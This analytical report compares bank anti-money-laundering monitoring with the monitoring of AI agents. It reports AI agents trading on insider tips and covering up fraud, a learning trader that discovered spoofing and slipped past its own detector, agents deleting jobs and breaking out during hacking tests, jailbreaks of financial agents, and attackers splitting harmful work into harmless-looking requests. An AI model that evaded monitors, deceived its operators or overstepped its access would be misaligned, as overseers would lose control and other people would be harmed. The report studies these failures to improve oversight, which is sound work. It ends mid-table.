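U.S. Bank capped its alerts partly because it had too few people to review them, and the great majority of alerts at most banks are false. Better software could ease both problems. In the best published trial on real bank data, machine learning cut the number of checks by a third to a half. About nine in ten of the remaining alerts were still false, and the trial could not show how much laundering the software missed.

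### Three ways to use a model

A fixed rule contains a limit that somebody chose. A machine-learning model instead derives its criteria from past cases. Banks can use one in three main ways:

- A model can rank the alerts that fixed rules raise. It compares each new alert with old ones that analysts reported or dismissed, and estimates the chance that this one deserves a report. Analysts then start at the top of the list.
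- A model can score customers directly. It summarises each customer's payments and background, compares the summary with those of customers who looked suspicious in the past, and sends the highest scores to analysts. No rule has to raise an alert first.
- A model can score accounts by their place in a network of payments. It starts with facts about each account, adds facts about the accounts that exchange money with it, and repeats this step to take in accounts further away.

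Some banks combine machine learning with fixed rules. HKMA's *Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026), a set of case studies from Hong Kong's banking regulator, describes a regional bank that kept its rules and added a model to rank the alerts those rules generate. The bank also added a second model that scores each customer from 0 to 1, drawing on the customer's links with others.

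### Ranking transactions at a Norwegian bank

In *Detecting money laundering transactions with machine learning*, Jullum, Løland and colleagues (2020) used data from DNB, Norway's largest bank, where two of the five researchers worked. They trained a model on transactions from April 2014 to June 2016 and tested it on 4,967 from the next six months. The bank's rules had flagged 2,557 of these, and its investigators had reported 147 of those to the authorities. The researchers drew the other 2,410 at random from transactions that had never raised an alert.

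The model used about 1,100 facts about each transaction, including the customers' age and nationality, their payments over the previous two months, and the results of earlier alerts about them.

| Share of the 147 reported transactions found | Checks, existing system | Checks, model | Reduction | False alert share, model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 95% | 2,429 | 1,565 | 36% | 91% |
| 80% | 2,046 | 1,008 | 51% | 88% |

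(The figures for the existing system assume that investigators take its alerts in random order, so finding 95% of the reported transactions takes 95% of the checks.)

In the existing system, 94% of alerts were false, so the model saved a lot of work without making a typical alert much more likely to be genuine.

Jullum and colleagues expect slightly better results in live use, because ordinary transactions are easier to recognise than false alerts. That seems too optimistic if the model scores every transaction. Wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary transactions would add 24 false alerts in the test, but 10,000 per million payments at the bank. The bank could avoid this by using the model only to rank alerts from its rules, but then the model could not find anything the rules missed.

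The study also shows the value of keeping dismissed alerts. Among flagged transactions, the model ranked a reported one above an unreported one 82% of the time. When the researchers trained the model without the unreported alerts, the figure fell to 71%. They suspect that some banks do not store these alerts.

### HSBC's before-and-after figures

HSBC and Google developed a system that generates risk scores from customers' records, their transactions and past suspicious activity. May (2023), in *Fighting money launderers with artificial intelligence at HSBC*, reports that the system produces 60% fewer alerts than the bank's old rules and finds twice as much suspicious activity in commercial banking and almost four times as much in retail banking. May, an HSBC executive responsible for fighting financial crime, compared the 12 months before the system's launch with the 12 months after it,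 leaving out the first month after the launch and adjusting for the time of year.

These are the companies' own figures, and both would benefit from the system looking effective. May's article appeared on the blog of Google's cloud business, which sells the software to other banks. HSBC told AML Intelligence (2025) that the system was now its core detection platform for transactional banking, and HSBC (2026) announced a new multi-year partnership with Google that includes work on financial crime.

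The sources also differ on what fell by 60%. HSBC's *Harnessing the power of AI to fight financial crime* reports a fall in "false positive cases", while May reports a fall in all alerts. Suppose the old rules raised 10,000 alerts, of which 500 were genuine, and the new system finds four times as many genuine cases. A 60% fall in all alerts would leave 4,000, half of them false, while a 60% fall in false alerts alone would leave 5,800, about two-thirds of them false.

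Either result would be far better than the Norwegian one. But a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the new software from that of other changes, such as a wave of scams or a looser idea of what counts as suspicious. The HKMA repeats the figures in a case study of an unnamed global bank, without describing an independent test. A fairer trial would run both systems on the same customers in the same months and have investigators review the alerts without knowing which system raised them.

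### Pooling data from several banks

Neither bank's model had data on what happened to money at other banks. A model with data from several banks could detect couriers who use different banks to pay the same company.

Two projects at the BIS Innovation Hub, part of the Bank for International Settlements, tested how much this helps. Both used synthetic customer and payment data in which the researchers had planted money-laundering schemes. The researchers therefore had a complete list of the accounts involved, which real banks lack.

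The BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora* compared a rule-based system with four machine-learning models. The data covered six countries, 29 financial institutions and more than 155,000 accounts, according to *Project Aurora Phase 2*. Rules applied to one institution's data at a time found at most 25% of the launderers, while a network model using data from every country found about 80%. Most of the models that learned from known cases produced fewer false positives than those rules, with about 40% fewer when they also used one institution's data at a time and about 75% fewer when they used a whole country's data.

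The rules also performed better with national data, so part of the gain came from the broader data rather than from machine learning. The project assumed that laundering patterns stay the same over time, but launderers have good reason to change them.

*Project Hertha*, by the BIS Innovation Hub and the Bank of England, was a harder test because the banks it simulated already used machine learning. The simulated data contained 1.8 million accounts, 308 million transactions and ten types of laundering scheme, three of which the researchers left out of the training data. The operator of a payment system, which sees transfers between all the banks but knows little about their customers, gave each bank a risk score to use in its own model. Every model flagged the riskiest 1% of accounts.

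| Share of illicit accounts found | Familiar schemes | New schemes | All schemes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Banks alone | 52% | 33% | 44% |
| Payment system alone | 48% | 31% | 39% |
| Banks using the payment system's scores | 57% | 41% | 49% |

The pooled scores helped the banks find 12% more illicit accounts. This gain is useful but much smaller than Aurora's, probably because the banks were doing better to begin with. The scores helped most with schemes that spread money across many accounts at different banks.

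These results also depend on the base rate. In Hertha's training data, 1% of accounts were illicit, which the researchers considered realistic. At that rate, if a model flags 1% of accounts and finds 49% of the illicit ones, about 51% of its alerts are false. If only one account in 1,000 were illicit and the model's error rates stayed the same, about 91% of its alerts would be false.

Pooling also raises a privacy problem. Aurora's researchers tried to encrypt all the payment data so that a central computer could analyse the data without revealing them, but the encrypted files were too large, so they encrypted only the identifying details and added random noise to the payment data. Hertha supplied the payment system with pseudonyms instead of names. The BIS Innovation Hub says real-world trials are essential to find out whether such arrangements are practical.

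### Learning from old reports

A real bank has no list of accounts used for crime, so it usually trains a model on its past reports. The model learns what analysts used to report, which can differ greatly from what criminals do.

Suppose a bank's customers made 1,000 laundering transactions last year, half of them cash deposits and half payments on false invoices. The bank's rules looked only for cash, and its analysts reported 400 of the deposits. The training data would label those 400 as suspicious and the other 600, including every false-invoice payment, as innocent. If the mix of crime stayed the same the following year, a model trained on this data might find 380 of the 400 deposits that analysts report. The bank would announce a detection rate of 95%, although the model had found only 38% of the laundering.

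A better model could even look worse. If it flagged 200 of the false invoices, the test would count them as 200 false alerts.

The Norwegian study has this limitation. It argues that predicting reports is the right aim, because the law requires a bank to report suspicion, and the bank rarely learns whether a suspect was guilty. This describes the bank's legal duty fairly, but predicting reports means that the 95% in the study's results is a share of the cases the old system had already found.

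Training on reports can also preserve analysts' prejudices and defensive habits. If analysts reported customers of one nationality too readily, a model with access to nationality data can learn to do the same. A model trained with data on earlier alerts may keep flagging the kinds of customers that the old rules tended to flag.

Dropping the labels does not solve the problem. Hertha also tested models that were given no examples of crime and looked for unusual accounts instead. They found 6% of illicit accounts, compared with 39% for models trained on known cases. Of the accounts they flagged, 92% to 95% were innocent. Even on new types of scheme, the models trained on known cases did better, finding 31% compared with 5%. Flawed labels may therefore be better than none, although Hertha's own labels were perfect.

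### Investigating transactions that raised no alert

The direct remedy is to pick unflagged transactions at random and investigate them as thoroughly as alerts. This would show roughly how much the software misses, and any crimes found would give the model examples that the old rules could not supply.

Estimating how much laundering raises no alert takes a lot of work. Suppose a bank investigates 3,000 random transactions out of a million that raised no alert, and finds nothing wrong. It can then be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 is laundering, which still allows for almost 1,000 cases. At two hours each, the investigations would take 6,000 hours, or about a year's work for three people. Investigators would also have to examine many innocent customers' affairs, and might still miss a well-forged invoice.

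A bank can learn more from the same number of reviews by sampling more heavily from transactions with moderately high scores. If 10,000 transactions fall in that range and 10 out of a random 500 prove suspicious, the bank can estimate that about 200 of the 10,000 are suspicious. It would still need to sample the lowest-scoring transactions, because laundering that the model scores as ordinary activity will be among them.

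Banks seldom seem to investigate a random sample of ordinary transactions. The tests that U.S. Bank stopped, and that TD Bank almost abandoned, covered only transactions just below a threshold. The Norwegian researchers' training and test data included 16,192 randomly chosen ordinary transactions, but nobody had investigated them. HSBC's published results do not mention investigating such a sample.

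### Reports that language models write

The models above produce scores, but since about 2024 banks have also begun to use large language models for the work that follows an alert. Such a system can collect the customer's records, search for outside information, recommend whether to dismiss the alert, and draft the report.

Axelsen, Licht and Damsgaard (2025), in *Agentic AI for Financial Crime Compliance*, built a prototype with a Danish start-up that was applying for a licence to handle crypto-assets. They tested it on 816,227 sales of digital collectibles linked to games, for which fixed rules had produced more than three million alerts. In one sample report, the system flagged possible market manipulation because a new account had repeatedly traded items back and forth with the same seller for $60 to $65 each, below the threshold for identity checks. The test data contained rule-based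 alerts rather than confirmed crimes, so the test could not measure how often the system's warnings were correct.

In December 2025, Katie Miller, deputy chief executive of the Australian regulator AUSTRAC, said the agency did not want a flood of "low-quality" computer-generated reports that contained a lot of data but little intelligence value, according to The Decoder's *Australia's financial regulator warns banks against flooding it*. She warned that banks might be sending large numbers of reports just to avoid penalties. Industry sources said AUSTRAC had privately reprimanded one major bank. But Miller also said banks were leaning towards fewer, better reports, so her warning is weak evidence that a flood had begun.

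AUSTRAC has since offered ministers a plan to reduce reports that add little intelligence, according to its February briefing, *Cost to small business* (2026). The agency is still pressing wealth managers and non-bank lenders to report more.

In *More SARs, not better ones*, Jim Richards, who used to run anti-money-laundering work at Wells Fargo, told Butler that he expects AI agents to produce more SARs, "not necessarily better" ones. Butler thinks a small team that now handles a few cases a week could handle dozens. Takáts's model also suggests that reports would increase, because a lower reporting cost makes defensive reporting more attractive.

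The argument for using language models is that human analysts often lack the time to investigate alerts properly. At 15 minutes per alert, an analyst can read the account history and little else. A language model could also check press reports, the customer's earlier explanations and company registers, such as the one that listed a Danske Bank customer as dormant. Better investigation could also reduce the number of reports by finding innocent explanations.

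The effect on the number of reports therefore depends on which part of the work a bank automates. Automating investigation helps it decide whether to report. If it automates only the drafting and still fears a fine for not reporting, it will probably send more reports, because it can easily file one instead of deciding whether one is needed.

A further risk is that a fluent, confident account of a weak suspicion can mislead a tired reviewer. Karataev (2026), in *Adding AI to money-laundering compliance introduces new risks*, argues that success increasingly depends on recognising when not to trust machine-generated intelligence. Authorities can also use language models to read reports, and Thomas says that AUSTRAC does. This may help with the volume, but it cannot supply a fact that the bank never checked.

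### Training monitors for AI agents

Developers already use AI models to monitor AI agents, and the label problem applies to these monitors too. Suppose human reviewers notice when a coding agent deletes a customer's files, but not when it weakens a software test so that its own code passes. A monitor trained on the reviewers' decisions will learn to treat weakened tests as normal work, and will score well when the developer checks it against those same decisions.

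Staging misconduct would provide correctly labeled examples, but only of the types someone thought to stage. In Hertha, the banks' detection rate fell from 52% for familiar schemes to 33% for new ones, even though the same project had designed both. Developers should therefore exclude some types of staged misconduct from the monitor's training and publish the monitor's detection rate for those types separately.

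It should also have people investigate a random sample of sessions that raised no alert. The agents' logs should make this easier than it is at a bank. A different AI model could help read the logs.

If a monitor drafts incident reports for an authority, each factual statement should cite the supporting part of the agent's log so an inspector can check it. The authority could also ask for one report per underlying fault, with a count of the sessions affected.

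Better monitors would save companies money, and an authority should ask how companies use the savings. In the Norwegian test, the model saved about 860 checks while finding 95% of the reported cases. A company could use the time saved to investigate 860 sessions that raised no alert, or it could employ fewer reviewers.

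## Experiments with AI agents in simulated markets and firms

A simulation records everything an agent does, including misconduct that a real bank's monitoring would miss. Researchers also control what the agent knows, what it is rewarded for and which rules apply. The results therefore depend heavily on whether they told the agent to misbehave, trained it to make money, or gave it ordinary work.

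### An insider tip

In 2023, Scheurer and colleagues had a language model play a stock trader, and it traded on an insider tip and hid this. Developers have long since replaced that model, but researchers still use similar scenarios. In *When Agents Collude* (2026), the agent works at a fictional trading firm called WhiteStone. A colleague named Sally tells it that Linear Group will soon announce a merger, which could raise Linear Group's share price. The misconduct rate is the share of runs in which the agent buys Linear Group shares on the tip.

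This test shows what a model might do when given an obvious opportunity to trade illegally, but not how often such opportunities would arise in real work. The score also doesn't reflect whether the agent hides its illegal trade, even though an agent that reports the trade openly is much easier to catch. A low score is hard to interpret because similar scenarios have circulated since 2023 and a newer model may recognise the test.

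In most such experiments, the agent acts against its company. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) tests agents in a simulated firm whose interests conflict with the law, and reports that the agents cover up fraud and violent crime. This case is harder for a system that relies on private monitors, because the company that keeps the logs benefits from the misconduct.

### Learning to spoof

An agent can also learn to manipulate a market without a tip or an instruction. In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) built a simulated stock market with 1,010 traders besides the agent, ten of which predict prices from the order book. He first wrote a spoofing program and trained a detector on its orders. In a test, the detector missed one of about 17,000 spoofing sequences.

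Byrd then replaced the program with a trader that used Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of what each action earns in each situation and favours the best one. Its reward was its profit minus a small fee for each request to the exchange. It could buy, sell, place orders just below the market price, and cancel them. Each version trained for ten simulated days and then traded for another ten, and Byrd repeated this ten times.

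| Trader | Its average daily profit | Detector score (0 to 1) | Average daily loss of nine order-book traders |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fixed honest strategy | $517 | 0.000 | $1,654 |
| Learner that cannot cancel orders | $405 | 0.000 | $1,776 |
| Unrestricted learner | $61,764 | 0.755 | $756,587 |
| Learner with penalised rewards | $19,987 | 0.072 | $86,130 |
| Learner steered away from suspicious actions | $21,871 | 0.043 | $83,964 |

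(The last column leaves out the order-book trader closest to the exchange.)

The unrestricted learner discovered spoofing by itself and earned about 120 times as much as the honest strategy. Byrd then used the detector to discourage spoofing. One version multiplied the learner's reward for a profitable trade by one minus the detector's score, so a $1,000 profit with a score of 0.75 counted as $250. In the other, the detector made suspicious actions less likely. Both versions cut the average detector score by at least 90%.

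Byrd concludes that these learners made good profits without learning to spoof. The last column casts doubt on this conclusion, because the order-book traders still lost about 50 times as much as they did against the honest strategy. The learner may have continued to spoof occasionally, or found another way to move prices that the detector did not recognise. The detector's score cannot show whether either happened, because the same detector had already shaped the learner's behaviour. Byrd acknowledges that the method can inhibit only behaviour that the detector recognises.

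A developer that trains its agents against its own monitor would have the same problem. It would need a second detector that was not used in training, and preferably a direct measure of harm, such as other traders' losses.

A detector that keeps learning may work better. *The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which a model learned to disguise spoofing as market making (offering both to buy and to sell). When the researchers trained a detector against it, the model eventually had to become an honest market maker to avoid detection. The paper's own case study only describes where such detectors could fit within a firm and a regulator. It doesn't run them, although Kurshan and colleagues say it shows layered controls containing spoofing in real time.

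### A cartel without an agreement

Traders can also do harm together without any of them breaking a rule. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which a few traders know an asset's true value. If they buy heavily when it is cheap, the price rises and their advantage disappears. As a group they would earn more by trading cautiously, but each would normally be tempted to trade more and take profit from the others.

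All the traders ran the same Q-learning program with the same settings. They could not communicate and kept track of only the previous period's price and asset value. They still learned to hold back on trading, and earned more than they would have in a competitive market. Prices became less accurate, and other investors bore the cost.

This happened in two ways. When there was little random trading and prices responded weakly to the asset's true value, the programs learned to keep each other cautious through the threat of punishment. If the price moved far from the level that cautious trading would produce, they traded aggressively, which reduced everyone's profits.

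When there was a lot of random trading, the programs traded cautiously because they learned badly. Suppose a bold order is equally likely to earn 30 or lose 10, for an average gain of 10, while a cautious order always earns 8. The program starts with the correct estimate of 10 for the bold order. After each bold order, its new estimate is 80% of the old one plus 20% of the latest result. (The full method also takes future profits into account.) One loss cuts the estimate to 6, so the program switches to cautious orders and rarely tries a bold one again. A gain would have raised the estimate to 14, but this would only delay the switch, since two losses after that would still reduce the estimate to about 5.

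Because all the programs make this mistake, they all trade cautiously and profit from it. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity". Programs that gave less weight to the latest result would be less prone to the mistake. But when the researchers let the programs choose how sophisticated to be, they could all settle on simple versions, even though any one of them could have gained by upgrading alone.

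Dou and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept, and their trading programs are far simpler than a language model. The researchers could recognise the excess profits because they knew the asset's true value and could calculate what competition would have produced. Records from a real exchange would show only modest orders and no messages between the traders.

### Current models doing ordinary work

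*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) gave the language models Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 legitimate work in 1,680 simulated sessions. The models either bought a set amount of an asset at low cost or acted as market makers. Each session lasted 12 simulated minutes, with one decision a minute. Surveillance rules checked for spoofing and for self-matches, in which a trader's buy order meets its own sell order. Manipulators use self-matches to make a market look busier than it is.

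The buying task raised no alerts. In market making, every alert was a self-match, in which a model's new order crossed its own earlier quote. Without any controls, Sonnet did this in 10 of 30 sessions, compared with 2 of 30 when the prompt included a one-sentence reminder about conduct. Haiku did it in 3 of 240 sessions. The reminder reduced Haiku's completed trading by about a fifth, with no detectable effect on alerts. Requiring every company to add such a reminder could therefore improve one model's conduct while only making another less useful.

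Controls that rejected self-matching orders before they reached the market eliminated the alerts. This would have happened even if the model had traded carelessly, so the absence of alerts shows only that the controls worked. The rejected orders are more informative about the agent. Of Sonnet's 89 rejected orders, 16 were attempted self-matches and 63 exceeded a limit on how many prices it could quote. The controls reduced Sonnet's completed trading by about 15%.

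In a separate test, Sonnet also refused in all 240 rounds to design a spoofing strategy, but an ordinary search program found strategies that evaded the surveillance rules.

*ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models follow trading rules stated in their prompts. Each session gave a model $100,000 and 30 decisions over ten simulated days, and the researchers planned 150 sessions for each of three models. The software rejected 8.9% of orders from GPT-6 Astra, 11.5% from Claude Fable and 18.9% from Kimi K3 because they broke a market rule or exceeded the trader's cash or holdings. Astra's figure is lower partly because it placed no orders in over 42% of sessions. Kimi completed only 77% of its sessions, so its figure is less reliable. Some orders failed because the prompt omitted information the model needed to check them.

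The models broke more rules when told to be aggressive. Astra's rejection rate was 14.6% with an aggressive persona and 3.2% with a conservative one, and Kimi's rates were 28.8% and 9.0%. Models told to maximise profit also had more rejections than those given a neutral instruction, but telling them to profit while avoiding detection had no consistent effect. These comparisons used different price paths, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Even so, an inspector should read a deployer's ordinary commercial instructions to its agents as well as looking for openly illegal ones.

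### Monitors that believe the explanation

Luo and colleagues also used language models as monitors, asking them to classify 900 synthetic trading records, half of which belonged to a manipulation scheme. Claude Fable found about 75% of the manipulative records, and about 75% of its alerts were correct. This implies that it flagged roughly a quarter of the innocent records, so if only 1% of records were manipulative, about 97% of its alerts would be false.

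A simple statistical model trained on 900 labelled examples outperformed all four language models in the test. It had an advantage because the same software had generated its training examples and the test records. The language models also relied on account names that hinted at a trader's role, which a real manipulator would not supply. All four did worse when the researchers replaced these names with neutral ones.

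In another test, the monitors judged 256 orders that an older DeepSeek model had placed, half of which the software had rejected. Given the rules and the state of the account, Claude Fable wrongly approved 8 of the 128 rejected orders. When it also saw the trader's explanation, it approved 19, an error resembling that of the Société Générale staff who accepted Kerviel's explanations. Adding an instruction to check the order explicitly reduced the wrong approvals to 2. The other three models showed no clear effect from the explanation.

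### Agents that customers manipulate

In these trading experiments, the agent's own decisions caused the problem. *FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead tested what happens when a dishonest customer tries to manipulate the agent. It gave ten models 856 malicious requests across 31 simulated workflows, including loan approvals and reviews of suspicious transactions. An attack succeeded if the agent took a forbidden action, such as approving a fraudulent application or leaking customer data.

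Success rates ranged from 6.7% against Claude Haiku 4.5 to 50% against Qwen3-Max. But a real criminal can try more than once. Yang and colleagues used eight techniques on each of 107 weaknesses, and at least one worked on 26% of the weaknesses with Haiku and 86% with Qwen3-Max. Asking the model to play a role generally worked better than technical tricks such as encoding the request.

Separate models that screened requests for attacks did not solve the problem. The best, LLaMA Guard 4, caught 61% of attacks but flagged 30% of 107 honest requests. At that rate, a bank with 10,000 honest requests a day would get about 3,000 false alerts. GPT-OSS-Safeguard would produce about 1,200 false alerts, but it caught only 22% of attacks.

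Developers have since released newer versions of most of these models, so the figures are weak evidence about today's agents. Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026), in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, also criticise FinVault for using generic compliance rules instead of named laws, which means that a successful attack in the test might not be a legal violation at a particular bank. FinVault's finding that insurance is more vulnerable than lending is even weaker, because it lists the review of insurance claims as a lending scenario.

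### Wrongdoing without intent

Human market abuse usually involves someone who intends to mislead others or exploit a secret. US law makes intent part of the definition of spoofing, and the derivatives regulator's guidance excludes reckless trading. The traders on the other side lose just as much money when a program learns to spoof by accident, but because of the intent requirement, Byrd thinks the program may not be breaking the law.

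Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, raises the same issue about Dou and colleagues' paper, asking how there can be wrongdoing without intent, or a secret agreement without an agreement. This is a fair objection to the word "collusion", but it does not address the finding that the programs earned excess profits at other investors' expense.

The intent requirement also protects people who make innocent mistakes. Without it, Sonnet's accidental self-matches could count as manipulation. A supervisor could avoid this by separating correction from punishment. It could require a company to fix an agent because of the orders the agent placed, and penalise the company only if it knew about the problem or failed to look for it.

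Language models write down reasons for their actions, but these reasons may not prove intent because they can be wrong about the action they accompany. In one of Luo and colleagues' sessions, DeepSeek wrote that a share had risen 15.4%, beyond the market's 10% daily limit. It still tried to sell at that price, and wrote that the order complied with all the rules. An investigator who read only the explanation might conclude that the agent had meant to break the rule, had misunderstood it, or had obeyed it.

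### Copies that make the same mistake

Different models can make the same mistake, just as copies of one model can. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) tested six models as investors, three of them versions of Claude. The agents bought the stocks with the best news, although the news score they relied on did not predict returns. This was poor investing rather than misconduct, but many agents following the same useless signal could still distort a price. Gong notes that the OECD, the Financial Stability Board and the Bank for International Settlements have all warned about AI models behaving alike.

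Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and each has a 1% chance per day of wrongly buying $50,000 of a particular stock. If the errors are independent, about ten agents make the mistake each day, for a total of about $500,000. If the same rare event triggers the error in every agent, no agent makes the mistake on about 99 days out of 100, and on the remaining day all 1,000 do, for a total of $50 million. A supervisor who looked only at the average number of errors would miss the difference, because it is the same in both cases.

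Direct evidence for this danger is limited. Dou and colleagues' identical programs influenced one another through prices, but they were not language models. Nandi and colleagues tested one agent at a time, and in Luo and colleagues' simulation, an agent's orders did not affect the price.

Similarity also helps supervisors, because a fault found in one copy probably exists in the others. But if a rare event triggers the fault, checking 500 copies under ordinary conditions will reveal no more than checking one. An inspector would learn more by testing one copy in 500 different situations.

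## What has been observed of deployed AI agents and their monitors

Most published figures on monitoring real AI agents come from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives the number of accounts the company bans. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, summarises how the company checks the agents its staff use. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes a search of old records for break-ins by its models. The table compares these figures with those of the 19 US banks.

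| | Activity checked | Flagged by software | Reviewed by people | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US banks, 2017 | – | About 16 million alerts | About 16 million | More than 640,000 SARs |
| Anthropic's customers, January to June 2026 | – | – | – | 11.4 million accounts banned |
| Anthropic's internal agents, 2026 | 0.02% to 100%, depending on the type of use | – | About 50 sessions a week | – |
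| Anthropic's search for break-ins, August 2026 | 481 million transcripts | 9.2 million | – | 4 incidents |

(A dash marks a missing number.)

In every row of the table, the firms produced their own counts. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, an otherwise critical review, thezvi (2026) concedes that Anthropic disclosed much of this without having to. A developer that published nothing would look safer, as do the Australian wealth managers that file no reports.

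The figure of 50 sessions a week is hard to interpret. AI models check the records of internal agents after the fact, a second stage filters out false alerts, and researchers read what remains. An increase would be a warning if the researchers read everything that passes the filter. But if the number is limited by how much they have time to read, like U.S. Bank's 500 alerts a month, it would stay at 50 however badly the agents behaved.

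### Bans and appeals

Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, *Platform Security*, 2025) and 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, *System Trust and Reporting*, 2025). It banned 1.45 million in the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, *System Trust and Reporting*, 2026) and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026.

This nearly eightfold increase could reflect more misuse, better detection or more customers. Anthropic does not break the bans down by reason, and some were for using Claude from countries where it is unavailable. Few of the bans seem to involve the most serious misuse. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, according to Hughes in *What Anthropic's MITRE ATT&CK Report Means for Teams Running AI Agents*. That total equals less than 0.1% of the number of accounts it banned in the second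 half of 2025 alone.

Appeals give a rough range for the number of wrongful bans. In the first half of 2026, 398,000 account holders appealed and 42,000 of them (about 11%) won, up from about 4% in the second half of 2024. If people who did not appeal had been banned by mistake just as often, there would have been about 1.2 million wrongful bans instead of 42,000. The true number is probably in between, because a fraudster with thousands of disposable accounts has little reason to appeal, while some innocent people give up. Banks cannot estimate even this range, because nobody can appeal against a secret report.

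Anthropic's closest equivalent to a SAR is a report of child sexual abuse material. Anthropic sent 15,079 of these to the US clearing house in the same six months. About 84% came from software that matches files with known images, which requires little judgement. The reports mostly concern what users upload, so they provide little evidence of how agents behave.

### Activity that no monitor saw

Anthropic has had a silent monitoring gap like Commonwealth Bank's. From May 2025 to April 2026, its filters against biological weapons work did not run on the conversations of about 50,000 contractors who give feedback on its models. The contractors had about 133 million exchanges in that period, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged.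 Anthropic later checked the transcripts it had kept. Apart from deliberate tests, the check flagged 62 transcripts, and the company found no worrying misuse in them.

In another case, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The company did not log that employee's AI use. The agent started other agents, also unmonitored, and one of them deleted many computing jobs. The company learned about the agents from the damage. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no record that could confirm this. It has since extended its monitoring to most internal use of agents, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

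Reviewers can also dismiss correct alerts. In spring 2026, Anthropic stopped changing the simulated tasks on which it trains its models, and flagged more than 10% of them for faults such as rewarding cheating. It found that reviewers had earlier dismissed some correct flags as false positives, which kept faulty tasks in training for longer. The share of alerts recorded as false would include those mistakes, so a high share can partly reflect poor reviewing.

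Outside the AI companies, Guda and colleagues describe agents that check the identity of new customers at a consumer lender. The agents settle about four in five cases on the same day, where staff used to need several days. The lender found its most serious problems through internal audit rather than simulated attacks, and a monitor that looks only for attacks would have missed them. The agents had consulted an outdated policy and demanded checks that customers no longer needed, and the auditors could not match the logs of the agents' actions to customers' cases.

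### Harmful projects in harmless pieces

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group, probably working for a state, that used Claude to break into other organisations' networks. The group divided the work into tasks that looked like ordinary security work and hid their overall purpose. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that other attackers, including criminals and lone individuals, have since adopted similar methods. Anthropic chose the cases in that report because they were notable, so, like enforcement records, they do not show how common the practice is.

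The espionage case resembles structuring in that each piece attracted less attention than the whole would have. But the false context helped hide the plan at least as much as the splitting did, so the case is closer to laundering money through false invoices, where each payment comes with a plausible explanation. A monitor that added up the requests would still miss the plan if it accepted the explanation.

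A dating-app fraud shows how little one conversation may reveal. The operators used Claude to play about three-quarters of the people on the apps, and it sent roughly 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Customers paid to keep talking, but neither the charges nor the deception was visible within a conversation, and the instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app. Other companies' models suggested replies for human workers and produced pictures, so each developer had only part of the evidence, like the five banks that each receive one courier's deposit. After discovering the scheme, Anthropic shared its findings with the other developers.

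To detect projects spread over many requests, a developer has to keep records and compare them over time. Anthropic has found several attacks on its customers only by looking across many requests, and it plans to keep 30 days of data on the use of its most capable models, according to ai.rud.is. Customers who chose the company because it kept no data would lose that protection. Thirty days is also much shorter than the five years that European brokers keep their analyses, and someone who spread a project over three months could still avoid detection.

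### Thousands of accounts

Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of another. The technique is common and legitimate, but some companies use it covertly on a competitor's model. In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued an advisory accusing Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and that the activity had begun by late 2024 at the latest. CyberScoop reports that the companies allegedly routed millions of requests through different accounts and platforms.

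Spreading requests across many accounts keeps each account's share small. In February, Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges across 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Lawfare, an average of fewer than 700 per account. Anthropic later accused Alibaba of running a campaign that peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 a day per account. A programmer running several agents might also reach that rate.

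This copying is much closer to structuring than the espionage case is. The copier needs many requests, so a monitor can add them up once the related accounts are identified. The accounts correspond to the couriers in structuring and are easy to replace. When Anthropic banned accounts in the campaigns it disclosed in February, others took their place within hours, according to Just Security. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated requests. The comparison is imperfect because the copier is evading bans and limits on who may use the service, rather than a publicly known reporting threshold.

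Anthropic now tries to trace accounts to the organisation behind them instead of banning them one at a time. This is equivalent to a bank's network rule. It also requires some users to prove their identity. Networks of accounts are another reason to distrust the total number of bans, since one operator with 20,000 accounts adds as much to it as 20,000 separate offenders.

People who copy AI models also look for the weakest controls, as Sze did among American banks. According to Anthropic, staff at Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, gave up trying to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model. They switched to an older Claude model and another American developer's model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and its figures include only the accounts it could attribute.

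### Four break-ins

In the cases above, people misused the AI. The four incidents in Anthropic's assessment arose from the models' own conduct, although all four happened during tests of hacking ability. Each model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's computer. Each was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The safeguards against hacking were off, as is usual in such tests.

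Anthropic later checked whether two of its monitoring systems would have detected this. One reviews records after the fact, and the other, called auto mode, can deny an action before the agent takes it.

| Model | What it did | Actions the later review would flag | Actions auto mode would deny |
|---|---|---:|---:|
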